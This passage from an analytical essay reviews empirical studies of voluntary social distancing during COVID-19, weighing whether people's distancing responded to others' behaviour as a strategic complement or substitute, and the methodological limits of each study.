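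Gosak and colleagues then built this response into a simulated epidemic on a social network. Contacts fall to a third of normal when 10% of people are infected, and recover as infection wanes. The peak is about as low as if a government had immobilised 40–50% of the population or cut everybody's contacts by 60–70%, and the epidemic passes more quickly. They argue that governments should compare a lockdown with an epidemic in which people distance voluntarily, instead of one in which nobody reacts.

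The fit is loose, however. No more than about 8% of participants were ill at once, so the response above that level is an extrapolation. The fitted curve also comes from the ill participants, whose decline in contacts could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The healthy participants' answers suggest that their contacts would fall to a third only when about 15% were infected. Cold weather and school holidays also reduce contacts in winter, and Gosak and colleagues could not separate these effects from that of flu. They derived a game between sick and healthy people, but their simulation uses the fitted curve instead of solving the game, so it can show how much a response to prevalence matters but not whether people's choices form an equilibrium.

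### Following the neighbours

If people in two neighbouring towns stop going out in the same week, the towns may be reacting to each other. They may also have heard about the same outbreak, or many of their residents may work for a company that has just closed its offices. Even if the towns influence each other, their behaviour moves together whichever one leads, like a person and their mirror image. Economists call this the reflection problem.

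Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Social Networks Shape Beliefs and Behavior*, show how easily shared news could be mistaken for imitation. They studied 12.8 million American Facebook users and compared people in the same zip code whose friends lived in different places. Those with friends in badly affected areas stayed home more, even when the friends lived over 100 miles away. On average, the probability of staying home rose from about 18% to 30% by April 2020. This rise was 8.8% larger, or about one percentage point, for people whose friends were one standard deviation more exposed to the virus.

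The places where having friends mattered changed with the epidemic, from Seattle in the spring to states such as Texas and Arizona in June. Users whose friends were more exposed were also more likely to post in support of restrictions, so their friends' experience seems to have changed what they believed. Two neighbours with friends in Seattle could therefore both have stayed home in March without either reacting to the other.

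In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the effect of other people's behaviour. They first estimated how shelter-in-place orders changed movement in 2,502 US counties between 1 March and 18 April 2020, using travel and Facebook friendships to measure the links between places.

| Change | Effect on the number of places people in a county visit |
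| --- | --- |
| The county's own order, ignoring orders elsewhere | −6.0% |
| The county's own order, allowing for orders in nearby counties | −4.0% |
| Orders in half of the nearby counties | A further −2.3% |
| Orders in all the other states it has links to | −13% |

By these estimates, when about a third of the states linked to a state issue orders, movement in that state falls as much as it would under its own order. A comparison across a border would miss most of the effect of other states' orders.

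To test whether people were reacting to the orders or to one another, Holtz and colleagues used two things that can keep people home for reasons unrelated to the virus, the weather and shifts in the kinds of business people visited. Rain in a friend's county, for example, keeps the friend indoors but gives no information about infection. When people in connected counties visited 3.0% fewer places, people in the county itself visited 5.6% fewer.

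This is good evidence of influence, but it does not show that distancing is a strategic complement for the reason in *Nash SIR*. A friend who stays home in another state does not make my local café any emptier or safer. If I stay home too, I am probably following the friend's example, or perhaps we are spending the evening on a video call.

In *Networked risk perception and behavioral bubbles*, Ilami, Comola and colleagues (2026) studied towns whose residents regularly visit one another, where other people's distancing does leave residents with less company. They followed 313 Massachusetts towns for 52 weeks from March 2020 and measured how long residents spent away from home. They linked the towns using phone records from January 2020, so the pandemic could not have shaped the links. To avoid the reflection problem, they related each town's behaviour to what the linked towns had done the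 week before.

When linked towns cut their time away from home by ten minutes a day, a town cut its own by about 2.3 minutes the next week, and by about 4.2 minutes if the others sustained the cut. A week with 100 new cases per 10,000 residents, a rate that only the worst-hit towns exceeded, reduced time away from home by about seven minutes. Infections in linked towns made no difference once Ilami and colleagues allowed for those towns' behaviour. They conclude that people respond more to what others do than to the risk others face.

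Lost company would produce the same pattern, because people have less reason to visit the next town if its cafés and offices are half empty. A shared shock might also produce it. If a large Boston employer sends its staff home, behaviour changes in every town they commute from, possibly in different weeks. Ilami and colleagues say they cannot rule out shocks that travel along the same links. Their main argument against a shared cause is that behaviour did not change together in socially similar towns without links. But their estimate for those towns is so imprecise that its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one they found among similar towns with links.

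Other people's distancing lowers my risk, partly by reducing infections, and so gives me less reason to distance. Ilami and colleagues compare towns at equal case rates, so their estimate also leaves out the effect of this fall in infections. Their result is therefore compatible with distancing being a substitute overall.

Gosak and colleagues tested more directly whether distancing decisions are strategic substitutes. Their game predicts that healthy people distance less when sick people distance more. In the flu data, the contacts of the two groups rose and fell together, so the researchers rejected the prediction and suggested that imitation or social norms explained the pattern. But both groups had fewer contacts in the weeks when flu was common, and that alone would make their contacts move together even if each group distanced less in response to the other's distancing.

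### What Mozambicans learned about their neighbours

Researchers can avoid the problem of shared circumstances by randomly varying what people know about others. Allen, Mahumane and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Misperceptions about Support for Social Distancing to Combat COVID-19*, did this by phone with 2,117 households in central Mozambique in 2020. Early in the pandemic, 98% of respondents thought that people should distance, but they guessed that only 69% of others in their community agreed. The researchers told a random group how high local support really was.

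In their model, this news can make people either more or less careful. If more of my neighbours distance than I thought, I am safer and can relax. But if many of them are still getting infected despite that, the virus must be more infectious than I thought. By the model's formula, raising the believed share of supporters from 69% to 98% lowers a supporter's effort by about 20% if beliefs about the virus stay the same. People become more careful only if they also raise their estimate of the virus's infectiousness by more than 12%. The model predicts that they raise it more where infection is common.

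The average effect of the news on distancing was close to zero. The news reduced distancing in districts with few cases, but in the district with the most cases it raised the share of people distancing by 9.2 percentage points, or about 70%. Experts the researchers consulted in advance had expected the news to increase distancing, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Correcting Perceived Social Distancing Norms to Combat COVID-19*.

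Allen and colleagues used an unusually strict measure of distancing. When asked, 95% of people said they followed the government's advice. Only 8% counted as distancing once they also had to report more precautions than most and have others in the community confirm their distancing.

Of these studies, the trial comes closest to testing whether the strategic relation changes with prevalence, and it finds the reverse of the order in *Nash SIR*, where distancing is a complement only while infection is rare. This does not refute the model. Participants learned what their neighbours thought, not how many of them were out, and people in *Nash SIR* already know how infectious the disease is. The households also lived in only seven districts, which must have differed in more than their case numbers. By the time of the treatment, half of the respondents already believed that every household in their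 community supported distancing.

### When a more infectious virus makes people less careful

The explanation for the Mozambican result holds only if people take more care when they think a virus is more infectious. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found the opposite in an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. At the end of March 2020 they showed one group a high expert estimate of the virus's infectiousness and another a low one. The more infectious participants believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to take protective measures.

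Fatalism can be a reasonable response. Kremer explained it by the risks a person already runs with other partners, and the expected course of the epidemic can have the same effect. In the SIR model without distancing, someone who avoids infection today has about a 20% chance of never catching the disease if *R*₀ is 2, but only a 2% chance if it is 4. If infectiousness per contact doubles, raising *R*₀ from 2 to 4, the risk of an outing doubles too, but the harm of being infected now instead of later falls by about nine tenths. The expected infection harm *X* therefore drops to about a fifth of its previous value.

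Akesson and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did. Their result is also consistent with the finding that customers stayed away where more people had died. People may infer from deaths that the disease is severe or already close by, either of which makes caution more worthwhile.

There is also evidence against the prediction that people are most careful just before a vaccine arrives. Allen and colleagues cite work by Andersson and colleagues in which the prospect of a vaccine lowered people's intention to distance. These people may have thought that the danger was nearly over.

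Akesson and colleagues also found that people greatly overestimated how infectious and dangerous COVID-19 was, whereas the thresholds in *Nash SIR* are for people who judge the risk correctly. Whether others' distancing makes a person more or less inclined to distance depends on the risk that person perceives, but whether it helps or harms them depends on the actual risk. Take the example where distancing starts to help others when 1% of people are infected without symptoms, and suppose everyone thinks *X* is five times as high as it is. Distancing then becomes a strategic substitute at 0.2%, and people begin to distance at 0.3%. Between 0.3% and 1%, people choose to distance and make one another worse off that day by doing so.

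### What others lose

The fall in visits varied widely between industries. Goolsbee and Syverson report a 99% drop for theatres and a slight rise for shops selling outdoor power equipment. Cronin and Evans report falls ranging from 39% in essential retail to 76% in hotels.

Phone records give only a rough idea of how large the economic spillover was, because they show visits but not spending. A shop loses little if a customer comes half as often but spends twice as much per visit. Government orders also moved some customers from restaurants and bars to grocers, so grocers' gains offset part of the losses.

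The records are more informative about whether customers helped or harmed one another. Goolsbee and Syverson ranked businesses within each state and industry by their number of visits in January 2020, and found that visits to the busiest fifth fell much more than visits to the others. If customers avoided a shop because it was crowded, each person who stayed away made it more attractive to the rest, so distancing had a positive externality among customers while harming the owner. But the busiest shops may also have depended on office workers and tourists, who had disappeared for other reasons.

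Losses among colleagues are even harder to measure. The visit counts leave out employees, and commuting data can show how empty an office was but not how much less its staff got done. Without a measure of how much people gain from each other's company, we can't tell whether distancing in the United States began to help others on balance in the first days of March 2020 or weeks later.

### Predictions that still need a test

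If distancing changes from a complement to a substitute as infection spreads, the influence of other people's behaviour should weaken and perhaps reverse. Ilami and colleagues make one estimate of this influence for a whole year, in which cases went from almost none to more than 100 per 10,000 residents a week. Holtz and colleagues cover only seven weeks. Separate estimates for weeks with few and many cases would help test for the change. But imitation could hide a reversal, because it leads people to do what others do at any prevalence. To account for imitation, a researcher would need to compare places where people can see one another's behaviour but gain different amounts from one another's company.

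The evidence on coordination is just as inconclusive. The sudden withdrawal in March 2020 could be the collapse that McAdams's review describes, where everyone stays home because everyone else does, or a response to news that everyone heard in the same weeks. Businesses recovered only slightly when orders ended, perhaps because customers were waiting for one another or were still afraid of the virus.

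Several equilibria can exist at the same moment only if, at some level of distancing, people respond to changes in others' distancing at least one for one. Holtz and colleagues estimate a response of nearly two for one, but a response that strong would make any small change grow until nearly everyone was home or nearly everyone was out. Ilami and colleagues estimate a response well below one for one, even in the long run. They write that a town that settles into caution tends to stay there, but by their pooled figures, a shift made by a whole group of linked towns would halve in less than two weeks and be about nine tenths gone after six. Even if the average response is below one for one, it could be steeper near a tipping point. To test this, a researcher would have to compare similar towns with the same prevalence, some recently crowded and others nearly empty, and see whether they stayed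 that way.
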